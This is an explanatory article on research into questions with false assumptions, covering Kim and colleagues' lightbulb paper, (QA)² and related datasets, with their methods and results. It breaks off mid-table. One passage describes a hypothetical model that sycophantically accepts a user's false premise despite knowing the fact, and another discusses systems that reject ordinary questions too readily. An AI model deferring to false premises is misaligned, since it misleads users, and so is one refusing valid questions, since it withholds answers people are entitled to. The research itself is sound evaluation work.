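# Najoung Kim's work on questions with false assumptions: the lightbulb paper and (QA)²

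## What is a false presupposition, and why does it mislead question answering systems?

A presupposition is something that a sentence or question takes for granted without stating it, and a false presupposition is one that is untrue. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" has a false presupposition because no linguist did. "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" also has one, because the chemist Martin Klaproth identified the element in 1789, decades before Curie was born. In January 2021, Google's search engine answered the first question with "Thomas Edison", and Microsoft's Bing answered the second with "1896". *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) reports both answers at the start of its study of question answering systems, which are programs that take a question in ordinary language and return an answer.

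Najoung Kim, the first author, is an assistant professor of linguistics at Boston University, where she studies meaning and generalization in people and machines. She did the 2021 work at Google while at Johns Hopkins University. She followed it with a dataset on the same problem, (QA)², in 2023 and a synthetic successor in 2024.

The two search engine answers would each fit a related question. Edison is the name most people would give for the inventor of the lightbulb, and 1896 is the year Henri Becquerel found that uranium gives off radiation. As answers to the questions the researchers typed, both endorse a falsehood, and so would any other name or date. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, explained why in a paper on computer systems that answer questions from databases. A direct answer is short for a whole sentence, so "Thomas Edison" stands for "Thomas Edison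 is the linguist who invented the lightbulb". If a question Q presupposes a proposition P, then Q together with any direct answer to it entails P, which means that the pair cannot be true unless P is. If the answer were Noam Chomsky instead of Edison, the sentence would still entail that some linguist invented the lightbulb. A user who knows little about Edison may conclude that he was a linguist.

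### Triggers and projection

When someone says "I love my hedgehog", listeners infer that the speaker owns a hedgehog, although the speaker asserted only that they love it. Kim and colleagues, who give this example, attribute this inference to the wording. Linguists call a word or construction that carries a presupposition a trigger. Starting from two standard lists, the researchers chose six kinds of trigger that are common in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page.

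| Trigger | Example | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Question word (who, what, where) | Who invented the zip? | Someone invented the zip. |
| Definite article (the) | Who is the current monarch of France? | France has a monarch, and only one. |
| Factive verb (discover, find out, prove) | When did astronomers discover that the Sun rotates? | The Sun rotates. |
| Possessive 's | What do the colours on Ecuador's flag mean? | Ecuador has a flag. |
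| Temporal clause (when, during, while) | Who was US president when the Berlin Wall fell? | The Berlin Wall fell. |
| Counterfactual (if + past) | Who would have been king if Edward VIII had not abdicated? | Edward VIII abdicated. |

A question can contain several triggers, and every question in the table has at least one, its question word. In the Curie question, the false assumption comes from "when", which presupposes that she discovered uranium at some time. "Discover" is factive only when a clause follows it, as in "discover that the Sun rotates".

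The usual test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence, or turn it into a question, and check whether the implication survives. "She likes Fred's sister", "She does not like Fred's sister" and "Does she like Fred's sister?" all imply that Fred has a sister, but only the first implies that she likes her. Linguists call this survival "projection", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) it is the hallmark of presupposition. Projection is also why a question can carry a false assumption even though it asserts nothing, since it keeps the presuppositions of the words inside it.

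Projection has exceptions. A speaker can cancel a presupposition by denying it, as when someone asks whether it was the knave who stole the tarts and is told that there is no knave. In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) tested how regularly presuppositions project. They took 1,279 passages containing ten kinds of trigger from a corpus of American English and wrote a version of each with the opposite polarity, usually by adding "not". Five people then rated how likely the presupposition was to be true. For temporal adverbs such as "before", the majority judgment was the same for both versions in 96.0% of cases. For verbs that take a clause, it was the same in only 31.3%, but that group mixed factive verbs like "realize" with verbs like "say" and "think", which linguists do not expect to trigger presuppositions. Kim and colleagues assume that presuppositions survive in who, what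 and when questions just as they survive negation, though they concede that the full picture is more complex.

### Do presuppositions belong to words or to speakers?

Philosophers have long argued about whether presuppositions are a property of words, as a list of triggers suggests. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The king of France is bald" is false, because it includes the false claim that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence is neither true nor false. On his view, one sentence presupposes another if the second must be true for the first to be either true or false. By 1964 he had softened this position slightly and thought it natural enough to call "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" false, since its topic is the exhibition, not the king.

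Stalnaker (1973) treats presupposing as something people do. A person's presuppositions are whatever they take for granted in a conversation, "often unconsciously", and treat as common ground, the information that the participants share. A speaker who uses a verb like "know" usually treats the clause after it as common ground, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from 2008, when the American general Dan McNeill told Reuters that he didn't know that Mullah Omar was alive, and didn't know if he was dead either. Nobody would conclude from this that McNeill took it for granted that Omar was alive. Stalnaker did not think that the speaker's kind of presupposition ruled out Strawson's kind, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Presupposition* point out.

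The choice between the two definitions determines what a question answering test counts as a false assumption. Kim and colleagues use trigger words, which a program can find by parsing the question, though they acknowledge that grouping all their triggers under one heading is a simplification. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) follow Stalnaker. Their dataset contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked how any action can happen if everything has an equal and opposite reaction, wrongly assuming that both forces act on the same object. No single word in the question signals this assumption, but the user would have had nothing to ask without it. The wider definition covers more of the mistakes real people make, but it is harder to agree on how to apply it. Yu and colleagues call it "inherently debatable" whether a given assumption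 is a presupposition, and they use the forum's most upvoted reply to decide.

Stalnaker's account also explains why people miss false presuppositions. If someone mentions "Fred's sister" to a listener who didn't know Fred had one, the listener normally adds her to the common ground and carries on. Linguists call this accommodation. It works well for uncontroversial information, and a listener who knows the presupposition is false can reject it. A search engine that returns "Thomas Edison" has in effect accommodated the presupposition that a linguist invented the lightbulb.

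### Kaplan's corrective reply

Kaplan's 1978 paper starts from the convention that, in cooperative conversation, a questioner should leave the respondent more than one possible direct answer. Someone who believed that no linguist invented the lightbulb would know that no name could be correct and would have no reason to ask for one. The respondent can therefore infer that the questioner accepts the assumption that a linguist invented it, or at least does not think it false. If the respondent knows that the assumption is false and does not say so, that silence confirms it. Kaplan concludes that the respondent has to deny the presupposition, a reply he calls a "corrective indirect response". For the lightbulb question, it would be "No linguist invented the lightbulb."

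The duty also applies when a question has a true direct answer. Suppose a customer in a shop that sells no knives asks which of the departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. "None" is correct, but it leaves the customer thinking that some department sells knives. Kaplan calls this weaker kind of assumption a presumption, which means that all but one of the direct answers (here, "None") entail it. A program that gives only correct direct answers can leave a user's false assumption uncorrected for a long time. In Kaplan's invented example, a user asks which students failed a course in spring 1977, whether anyone failed it and how many passed, and gets "Nil", "No" and "Zero" before thinking to ask whether the course ran at all and learning that it had not.

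Kaplan built a system, CO-OP, that avoided this without general knowledge of the world. It turned a question such as "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" into a graph, with a node for each set the user had mentioned (students, Fs, linguistics, courses) and a link for each relation between them. If the full query returned nothing, CO-OP ran each connected piece of the graph separately and reported the smallest piece that came back empty, with a reply such as "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The pilot version worked on a live database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. When a user asked for "the contact" at NASA headquarters and there were several, CO-OP listed them without objecting. Kim and colleagues suggest much the same for questions that wrongly assume there is only one answer. For other false presuppositions, their 2021 system aims to give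 Kaplan's kind of reply. It generates a question's presuppositions, checks them and explains any that fail. Yu and colleagues also adopt this kind of reply.

### False presuppositions and unverifiable ones

CO-OP could test an assumption because a database is meant to be a complete list. If the university's records contain no linguistics courses, there very probably are none. Articles and web pages are not complete in this way, so false presuppositions need to be distinguished from unverifiable ones, which the available source does not support, whether or not they are true.

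A presupposition can lack evidence without being false, as two questions from Natural Questions show. One user asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy. Mars is a private company and has no stock symbol, so the presupposition is false. Another asked where the film *How to Make an American Quilt* takes place. The Wikipedia page paired with the question has no evidence that the film takes place anywhere, though it obviously does. A program that treated every unsupported assumption as false would tell this user that the film takes place nowhere. Kim and colleagues check each question against one Wikipedia page, so they word their corrections as "we could not verify that" rather than calling the assumption false. Yu and colleagues judge presuppositions against general knowledge, and find false ones in 25% of their Reddit questions but in fewer than 5% of Natural Questions. They attribute the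 low figure to heavy filtering of the Google queries.

Proving an assumption false is harder than failing to find support for it, because people seldom write down what did not happen. Kim and colleagues connect this with reporting bias, the tendency of texts to leave out some kinds of fact. Encyclopedia writers have no reason to mention that no linguist invented the lightbulb. The denial is also harder to establish logically. One example is enough to make "Some linguist invented the lightbulb" true, but denying it means claiming that everyone who invented the lightbulb was not a linguist. To establish that from texts, a system has to know who the inventors were, be confident that the list is complete, and rule out linguistics for each of them, when biographies rarely list the professions a person did not have.

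A system can sometimes detect a false presupposition from a fact that contradicts it. A page that credits Klaproth with discovering uranium in 1789 contradicts the assumption in the Curie question, and a page that describes Mars as privately owned implies that it has no stock symbol. But the system has to find that page and draw the inference. Another query in Natural Questions asks when the fourth *Back to the Future* film comes out, and there may be no page that says the film doesn't exist.

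### One document or the whole web

How a system fails depends on what it can read and whether it is allowed to decline to answer. Some systems answer from a single given document and can return "Unanswerable". Kim and colleagues call these systems "closed-book", though other researchers use that term for models that answer from memory alone. In 2021, such a system would ideally have returned "Elizabeth II" when asked for the current monarch of the United Kingdom and "Unanswerable" when asked for the monarch of France. The user still would not learn that France has no monarch, because "Unanswerable" could also mean that the question was badly formed or that a search had fetched the wrong document.

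An open-domain system searches a large collection of text, and in the setup that Kim and colleagues describe it has no "unanswerable" option, so it always returns an answer. Pages about the invention of the lightbulb match most of the words in the lightbulb question and mention Edison often. If nothing in the system checks the remaining word, "linguist", it will answer "Edison". The larger collection also contains a page about Klaproth that could correct the Curie question, but a search on the words of that question will tend to return pages about Curie. Yu and colleagues found that the models they tested could spot presuppositions moderately well but struggled to tell whether they were true, in large part because retrieving the relevant evidence was hard.

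### Untruthful answers, hallucination and sycophancy

An answer is untruthful if it states or implies something false, whatever the cause. "Thomas Edison" and "1896" are both untruthful because they imply something false. Hallucination is a narrower fault, in which a system invents content that neither its sources nor the facts support. These two answers are probably not hallucinations, since both have a real connection with the subject. A language model that named a fictitious Victorian philologist and gave a patent date would be hallucinating. False presuppositions encourage hallucination because the question asks for a name when no true one exists.

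Sycophancy is agreeing with users, or telling them what they seem to want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Diagnosing it requires some sign that the system had the correct information. Suppose a model answers "No" to "Did Marie Curie discover uranium?" but gives a year when asked when she discovered it. Ignorance cannot easily explain the second answer. The model may be deferring to the user, or it may have failed to check an assumption that the user never put as a question. If it also made up the year, the answer is untruthful and hallucinated, and possibly sycophantic. Teaching the model more about uranium would not help, since it already had the fact it needed.

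## What did the 2021 lightbulb paper find and build?

Kim and colleagues first counted how often people's questions rest on a false assumption, since two odd search results can't show that. They took the questions from Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries that also supplied the Mars candy example.

### Why half of Natural Questions has no answer

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues at Google built the *Natural Questions* dataset (2019) from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed within a short period. They filtered out most of the queries that were not questions and kept those for which Google's top five results included a Wikipedia page. About 50 annotators then worked through the pairs of question and page, averaging 80 seconds per pair. The annotator first judged the question without the page and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, a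 request for opinion, or dependent on "clear false presuppositions". If the question passed, the annotator marked the passage on the page that answered it, or recorded that there was none. Annotators rejected 14% of the questions and found no answer for another 37%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept all of these in the dataset because they consider deciding whether to answer a core part of the task.

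The rejected questions include some with false presuppositions and some with other faults, and the "no answer" label doesn't distinguish between them. Kim and colleagues therefore hand-sorted a random sample of 100 wh-questions (those with a word like "who", "what" or "when") for which all five annotators had found no answer. Two of them independently judged whether an unverifiable presupposition explained each failure. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.586 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that even specialists find these cases hard to judge.

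The two agreed that 30 of the 100 questions had a failed presupposition. It came from the question word in 19 of them, from "the" in ten and from a factive verb in one. For another 21, the researchers thought that mentioning a presupposition would only partly help. Nine of those had a reference the system could not resolve, as in "what kind of vw jetta do i have", and six came with the wrong page. One user who asked when the Salvation Army came to Australia got an article on the Safe Schools Coalition Australia. Eight of the 100 could be answered from the page, though five annotators had each missed the answer.

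To extend the result to the whole dataset, the researchers noted that wh-questions make up about 69% of the development set, the part used to test systems while they are being built. They multiplied this by the 30% from the sample to estimate that unverifiable presuppositions explain about 21% of the unanswerable questions. This assumes that wh-questions are equally common among answerable and unanswerable questions, and it leaves out presupposition failures in other kinds of question. The sample was also only 100 questions, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 15% to 27%. Yu and colleagues give a figure of under 5% for the same dataset, which is compatible with this estimate because they counted only false presuppositions, as a share of all questions.

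### Which answer would people prefer?

The next experiment tested whether users would rather be told about the failed presupposition than get the usual reply. Kim and colleagues chose 100 new unanswerable questions in which two of the researchers, working independently, were confident that a presupposition had failed. One was "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel". They prepared four answers to each question.

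The first answer was "This question is unanswerable." The second added "because we could not verify that" anyone can buy the squirrel anywhere. In the third, the reason was a random sentence from a related Wikipedia article, in this case that the squirrel grows to 20 centimeters and glides from tree to tree. The fourth came from Dense Passage Retrieval, an open-domain system that searches all of Wikipedia. The researchers edited its output into a complete sentence, here about the owner of a "prodigal gnome" who had decided not to sell it on eBay.

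Five raters on an internal Google platform compared all six pairs of the four answers to each question, making 600 comparisons each. They could also call both answers good or both bad. They preferred the presupposition answer to each of the other three, most clearly to the bare "unanswerable". Their preference for it over the fourth answer suggests that searching more pages does not solve the problem.

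The random sentence controlled for length. An answer that names a presupposition is always longer than "This question is unanswerable", and people may just like longer answers that stay on the subject. If that were the whole explanation, raters should have liked the random sentence about as much. They didn't, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. But the control has a weakness, because the squirrel's size doesn't explain anything and raters may have been marking down the non sequitur. A short, sensible paragraph about the squirrel that didn't address buying one would have been a stronger control.

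The presupposition answers were also better than the researchers' system could produce, because people who already knew which assumption had failed wrote them by hand, in more fluent English than the system's templates allow. The study therefore estimates how much users would like a system that never made a mistake, whereas the Dense Passage Retrieval answers were that system's real output, errors included. The five raters were a narrow group, all from one company's platform, and they were judging questions they had not asked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that preference is only one measure of a good answer and mention trustworthiness as another. They did not test whether raters would notice if an explanation was wrong.

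### Three steps from question to explanation

The query about the fourth *Back to the Future* film shows how the researchers' system arrives at such an answer:

1. **Generation.** A parser breaks "when does back to the future part 4 come out" into its grammatical parts. A rule for "when" removes the question word, turns the rest into a statement and puts "there is some point in time that" in front of it.
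2. **Verification.** A second program compares this statement with the sentences of the Wikipedia page that came with the question. If none of them supports it, the program labels it unverifiable.
3. **Explanation.** A template adds "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that" to the front of the statement.

The result is clumsy but understandable. The researchers suggest that a more fluent model would have written that it could not verify that the film "will ever come out".

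The generator has a rule for each kind of trigger and applies every rule that fits a question. For "when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac", it produces separate statements that such a year exists and that there is only one.

One author checked 162 generated presuppositions from 53 questions and judged 134 (82.7%) valid. Eighteen were ungrammatical. The other ten were grammatical, but the question did not presuppose them. For instance, the rule for possessives turns "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree. The generator also produces the presupposition that Estella has a mother from a question about who Pip believes is Estella's mother, although the phrase sits under "believe" and may describe only what Pip thinks. This is the projection problem, which rules based only on grammar cannot solve. The sample averages about three presuppositions per question, so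 an error rate of 17% per presupposition would affect more than 17% of questions.

The phrase "we could not verify" allows for evidence on pages the system has not read. However, a user who asks for the Mars stock symbol learns only that the system found no evidence of one, not that Mars is a private company. The raters in the preference study still preferred this cautious wording.

### Checking a presupposition against a page

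Verification was the hard step, so Kim and colleagues measured it separately. They first corrected the generator's output by hand and removed anything that was not a presupposition. Two of them then labelled 462 presuppositions as verifiable or not, depending on whether the linked page stated or implied them. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.658, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The team kept 228 for testing.

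Their main tool was natural language inference, the task of deciding how the meaning of one sentence bears on another. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs for this task. People read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three more: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that might be either (neutral). "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are a neutral pair, though one of the five people who labelled it chose entailment.

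Presupposition verification fits this form if the page is the premise and the presupposition is the sentence to test. Whole articles are too long for such models, so the researchers tested each sentence of the page separately and counted the presupposition as verifiable if at least one sentence supported it. They used a language model called ALBERT, trained on either MultiNLI or QNLI. QNLI, one of the tasks in *GLUE* (2018), pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Neither version was trained on presuppositions.

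The researchers then tried three ways of doing better:

- **Further training.** They collected human judgments on 15,929 pairs of a presupposition and a Wikipedia sentence, and continued training the QNLI model on them. This accustomed it to stilted statements such as "'year of the cat in chinese zodiac' is contextually unique".
- **Fact verification.** They borrowed a model built for FEVER, a task in which a system checks claims against Wikipedia. It can weigh several sentences together, which should help with uniqueness. No single sentence is likely to establish that there is only one of something.
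- **A rule-based hybrid.** They ran the presupposition generator on the page as well as the question, then had the QNLI model compare the two sets of presuppositions. A page may take for granted what it never states. Simple text matching would not have worked, because Wikipedia tends to describe things with more modifiers than a search query does.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "verifiable" | 78% | 0.44 |
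| ALBERT trained on MultiNLI | 51% | 0.50 |
| Fact verification model | 66% | 0.54 |
| ALBERT trained on QNLI | 73% | 0.55 |
| QNLI model with further training | 76% | 0.58 |
| Hybrid, using the page's sentences and presuppositions | 77% | 0.59 |
| Hybrid with further training | 79% | 0.60 |

QNLI transferred better than MultiNLI, possibly because its sentences also come from Wikipedia. The fact verification model gained nothing from its ability to combine evidence. On macro F1, every method beat a program that doesn't use the page, but only the last method beat it on accuracy, by one percentage point.

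The two measures disagree because 78% of the presuppositions were verifiable. Accuracy counts every correct label equally, so a program can score 78% without finding a single problem. F1 starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the program's uses of a label that were correct, and recall is the share of the cases deserving the label that received it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

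F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "verifiable" has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 is 1.56 / 1.78, or 0.88. Its F1 for "not verifiable" is zero because it never uses that label. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.44. The rare label counts for half of the score, though it applies to only 22% of the cases. Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that researchers also use a second formula under the same name. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, as here, because lopsided errors are less able to inflate the result.

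If Kim and colleagues used the recommended formula, the two scores give a rough idea of how their best model performed. Out of 100 presuppositions, 22 of them unverifiable, it would have caught about five of the 22 and wrongly flagged about four of the other 78. These counts could be off by one or two because the scores are rounded. Even so, a system using this verifier would miss most failed presuppositions, and in perhaps four of every nine explanations it would tell users that it could not verify something the page supports. The raters in the preference study never saw an explanation of that kind.

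### Adding presuppositions to a working system

In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues dropped the explanations and tested whether presuppositions could help an ordinary question answering system find answers, or recognize that there were none. They used ETC, which Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues (2020) had designed for long documents. A standard Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, compares every piece of text with every other piece, and the computation this requires usually limits it to about 512 word pieces. Half of the inputs in Natural Questions are longer than about 4,000. ETC compares each piece only with its neighbors and a small set of "global" tokens, which are compared with the whole document and carry information between distant parts.

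The researchers tried two ways of adding presuppositions. In the flat version, they appended the generated presuppositions and the verifier's labels to the question. In the structured version, they gave each presupposition its own global token, set to 1 if the verifier found support for it and 0 if not.

| Added to the question and page | Average F1 | Accuracy at spotting unanswerable questions |
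|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 | 0.695 |
| Presuppositions only (flat) | 0.641 | 0.702 |
| Labels only (flat) | 0.645 | 0.687 |
| Both (flat) | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Both (structured) | 0.649 | 0.703 |

Average F1 is the mean of two scores, one for finding the right passage and one for finding the short answer within it. The structured version raised it by 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. Kim and colleagues note that ETC had recently brought a gain of about two percentage points on the same dataset. Ainslie and colleagues' original ETC scored slightly higher than the 2021 team's improved version, at 0.746 for passages and 0.558 for short answers against 0.743 and 0.555. The original used an extra procedure for choosing answers, which the 2021 team left out because they only wanted to measure the difference that presuppositions made.

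Accuracy at spotting unanswerable questions rose from 0.695 to 0.703. On McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong, the improvement reached an 89% confidence level. That is short of the customary 95%, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. Even if the gain is real, the verifier's labels may have had little to do with it. The model scored 0.702 when given presuppositions without labels, and did slightly worse than the original when given only the labels.

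The net change was small because the structured model's wrong switches canceled most of the benefit of its correct ones. The model correctly switched from an answer to "unanswerable" on 11.9% of the unanswerable questions, and from "unanswerable" to an answer on 6.7% of the answerable ones. Kim and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that the presuppositions were having the intended effect. But the model also made wrong switches at a rate of about 9% in each direction.

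One of the correct switches came on the question "who played david brent's girlfriend in the office", which Natural Questions pairs with a page about the British sitcom's Christmas specials. The original model answered "Julia Davis". Davis voices a woman Brent arranges to meet, but according to the page, that woman isn't his girlfriend. With the presupposition "David Brent has a girlfriend" in its input, the structured model changed its answer to "unanswerable". The researchers say only that it was "possibly" using the presupposition, because the output doesn't show why a prediction changed.

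The structured model did worse than the original on a question about Lōihi, an underwater volcano near Hawaii. The user asked "what is loihi and where does it originate from", and the original model correctly found "Hawaii hotspot" on the page. The generator produced the presupposition "there is some place that it originates from". This is true and the page supports it, but the verifier labelled it unverifiable. The verifier receives the presupposition without the question, so it could not determine what "it" referred to. As a result, the structured model withdrew the correct answer.

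Kim and colleagues conclude that noisy verification labels are the main bottleneck. The Lōihi case and the verifier's low scores fit that diagnosis. It would also explain why adding the labels to the presuppositions made so little difference, though ETC may instead have had trouble using them. Giving the model correct labels written by people would have distinguished between the two explanations, but they report no such test.

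## What do (QA)² and its synthetic successor test?

The 2021 study judged each presupposition against a single Wikipedia page. In 2023, Kim, Phu Mon Htut, Samuel Bowman and Jackson Petty published (QA)², a dataset without this restriction. The name stands for "question answering with questionable assumptions". An assumption is questionable if it is false or unverifiable in the world at large. This account of (QA)² is based on later papers that used or criticized it.

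### Search queries, half of them ordinary

(QA)² consists of real search engine queries. *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) reports that the dataset has 32 questions for adapting a system to the task and 570 for evaluating it, and that half the questions in each group have false presuppositions. One query, "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", seems to assume that the ship was built in Southampton. It sailed from Southampton but was built in Belfast.

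The new standard can change a question's label. In the 2021 study, the question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel failed because the page on the animal did not show that anyone could buy one. By the 2023 standard, a single pet shop selling these squirrels would make the same question ordinary. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but labeling takes more work because annotators have to search beyond one page, and explicit denials are rare there too. They can call an assumption "questionable" without deciding whether it is false or only unsupported.

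The ordinary questions are there to catch systems that object too readily. If every question in a test had a false assumption, a program that rejected everything would get full marks. This could happen on *MultiHoax*, a later dataset by Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), because all 700 of its multiple-choice questions contain a false premise and the correct option is always "I do not know". On (QA)², a program that always objects would be right half the time. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that catch more false presuppositions also tend to reject more true ones.

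A test also works better when its ordinary questions resemble the ones with false assumptions. Han and colleagues used only the false-assumption half of (QA)² and took their ordinary questions from a biomedical dataset. Their system, running on GPT-4, correctly classified about 74% of the questions with false assumptions and 75% of the ordinary ones. But the first group included topics like the Oscars and the second topics like genes, so the model could have separated them partly by subject.

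### Scoring the answers

(QA)² used human judges to decide whether each answer was acceptable. Because this is slow, it also proposed a task that a program can score, false assumption detection, in which the model says whether a question contains a false assumption. *Syn-QA2* (Daswani, Sawant and Kim, 2024) reports that accuracy on this task correlates well with human judgments of the answers.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) scores the same questions differently. When a question has an invalid assumption, a response counts as correct if it avoids a direct answer. Both a bare "I don't know" and Kaplan's corrective reply would pass, although the first leaves the user's mistake in place.

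The (QA)² team also tried task decomposition, in which the model works through smaller steps, such as detecting false assumptions, before it answers. Daswani and colleagues describe the benefit as limited. Han and colleagues' results with GPT-4, scored by word overlap with a reference answer, are consistent with this. GPT-4 scored 24.8 with a plain prompt, 26.1 when told to reason step by step, and 26.3 with task decomposition added.

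Their own method, PreWoMe, also breaks up the task but scored 30.0. The model first lists the question's presuppositions, then comments on whether they are true and writes itself an instruction for answering. Without the list, the score fell back to 24.7. Scores based on shared words are crude, since an answer can resemble the reference and still accept the false assumption. However, Wang and Blanco also found, in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (2025), that generating and checking individual assumptions improved the results of five models.

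Language models had made the first of these steps much easier by then. Han and colleagues checked 395 presuppositions that GPT-4 had extracted from 150 questions and found that the questions assumed 391 of them, or 99%. The figure for the 2021 rule-based generator was 83%, on a different sample.

### CREPE and FalseQA

CREPE, which Yu and colleagues released at almost the same time as (QA)², also checks presuppositions against general knowledge, but it relies on Reddit users to supply it. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and decide whether the comment identifies a false presupposition, and a third breaks ties. If it does, they write out the presupposition and a correction. A model has to detect false presuppositions and write the same two statements, either from the question alone or, in an easier version, with the comment as well.

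This saves the annotators from searching the web for every question. But if the top commenter overlooks a false assumption, the question goes into the dataset as an ordinary one. The method also finds mistakes that no list of trigger words would catch. In a sample of 50 questions with false presuppositions, 22% assumed a false connection between facts and another 22% gave something a property it lacks. One user asked how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands, not knowing that the blocks are weak. Only 6% wrongly assumed that something existed.

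For *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) had twenty annotators invent questions with false premises instead of collecting them. They thought false premises were too rare in ordinary text to collect easily, and they wanted ones that anyone would spot. The annotators wrote 2,365 questions for the dataset, FalseQA, such as "How long has the Sun been transparent?", and explained what was wrong with each. They then edited each question as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates in "List a software that is developed by Edison".

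A minimal pair is two questions that differ only in the detail being tested. Without such pairs, a model could learn to recognize the style of a trick question instead of checking its premise. But these questions are less realistic, because hardly anyone who wants information asks about the color of human wings.

FalseQA mainly tests whether a model uses knowledge it already has. Hu and colleagues asked four large language models, including GPT-3, whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. All four accepted that tigers lay eggs, and GPT-3 said their eggs were larger. When the researchers asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, all four answered correctly. CREPE's questions often need specialist knowledge, so a model can fail them because it doesn't know the facts.

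### Can a false assumption become true?

Shafiei and colleagues object that (QA)² includes unverifiable claims that may become true. Their example is "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?", which assumes that the streaming service will get the animated series' fifth season. That assumption can be false one year and true the next. They conclude that the dataset is less suitable for testing false premises that persist.

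They are right that such labels go out of date. A model with newer information could give the correct release date and lose a point. But people do ask questions like this. The query about a fourth *Back to the Future* film, which Kim and colleagues used in 2021, has the same problem. A test that left out all such questions would be a poor measure of how systems handle announcements, releases and elections. Recording the date of each label and rechecking the questions would solve the problem without discarding them. How much outdated labels distort scores on (QA)² depends on how many of its labels can go out of date, and Shafiei and colleagues give one example but no count.

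The objection also conflates whether an assumption can change over time with whether anyone can verify it. A streaming service can announce tomorrow's release today, which makes an assumption about that release easy to check. A claim about a private conversation in 1850 will never change, but it may never be verifiable.

### Making false assumptions to order

Popular search queries leave out the "long tail", the enormous number of questions that people rarely ask. Labeling popular queries also takes a lot of work. CREPE's test set, the largest that Daswani and colleagues knew of in 2024, had 751 questions with false assumptions. At Boston University, they created Syn-(QA)², which has 1,812 minimal pairs, each made up of two questions that differ only in one name.

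They built 1,165 of the pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts:

1. **Sample a relation.** They chose 21 relations, such as "relative of", and sampled 200 pairs of names for each. One true fact was that the Indian actors Imran Khan and Aamir Khan are relatives.
2. **Swap in a similar name.** A program replaced the first name with one that shared enough properties with it, such as occupation, birthplace and awards. Imran Khan became Ranbir Kapoor, another actor. If nobody was similar enough, the program skipped the fact.
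3. **Fill a template.** "What is the familial connection between x and y?" produced an ordinary question about the two Khans and a false one about Kapoor and Aamir Khan.
4. **Check by hand.** The researchers removed any pair in which the new name also fitted the relation.

The last step removed about 40% of the 1,953 candidates. It can't remove every error, as the researchers acknowledge, because few sources mention that two people are not related.

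These questions are "single-hop", meaning that each depends on one fact. The other 647 pairs are "multi-hop" and require several facts in sequence. They come from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies each question with relevant Wikipedia articles and some distractors. When a question contained the title of a relevant article, the program replaced it with the title of the most similar distractor, measured by how many Wikipedia categories the two articles shared. Roger O. Egeberg and Steven K. Galson, for example, share the category for American public health doctors, but they also share "Articles with ISNI identifiers", which is unrelated to how alike they are.

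Shafiei and colleagues also criticize this swapping, arguing that it can produce unnatural wording and leave it unclear whether an assumption is false or merely unverifiable. Some of the questions are odd. One asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who died almost a century before she was born. Nobody would type that into a search engine, but it has a definite answer key, and comparing it with its twin isolates the effect of the false assumption.

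### Results from 2024

Daswani and colleagues tested five language models, all now old. The main prompt included four solved examples, two of which had false assumptions, such as "When did Julius Caesar conquer Australia?" Guessing would score 50% at detecting false assumptions. The best scores were GPT-3.5's 62% on single-hop questions and GPT-4's 67% on multi-hop questions. Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not help much.

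Several models hardly distinguished false assumptions from true ones. Llama-2 said "yes" to most questions of both kinds and scored 50%. Flan-T5 answered "no" far more often than "yes" and scored 49% and 48%. PaLM-2 also answered "no" more often, but that doesn't explain its 14% on multi-hop questions, since always answering "no" would score 50%. It may have given many replies that were neither "yes" nor "no", as Flan-T5 did when given no examples.

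GPT-4 did better on the natural questions of (QA)², where its detection accuracy was 74%. Daswani and colleagues take this as evidence that rare subjects make false assumptions harder to detect. That is plausible, but the synthetic questions' stranger wording could also explain the difference. Adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points, to 77% on single-hop and 76% on multi-hop questions. The researchers tried this on only 120 pairs from each set because of the cost, about $100.

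### Why was detection harder than answering?

Daswani and colleagues found that models had more trouble saying whether a question contained a false assumption than answering such questions well. This surprised them, because a model presumably has to notice a false assumption to answer well. Two of the researchers judged 100 answers from each model on each set, half of which were to questions with false assumptions.

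| Model and question type | Correct detection | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
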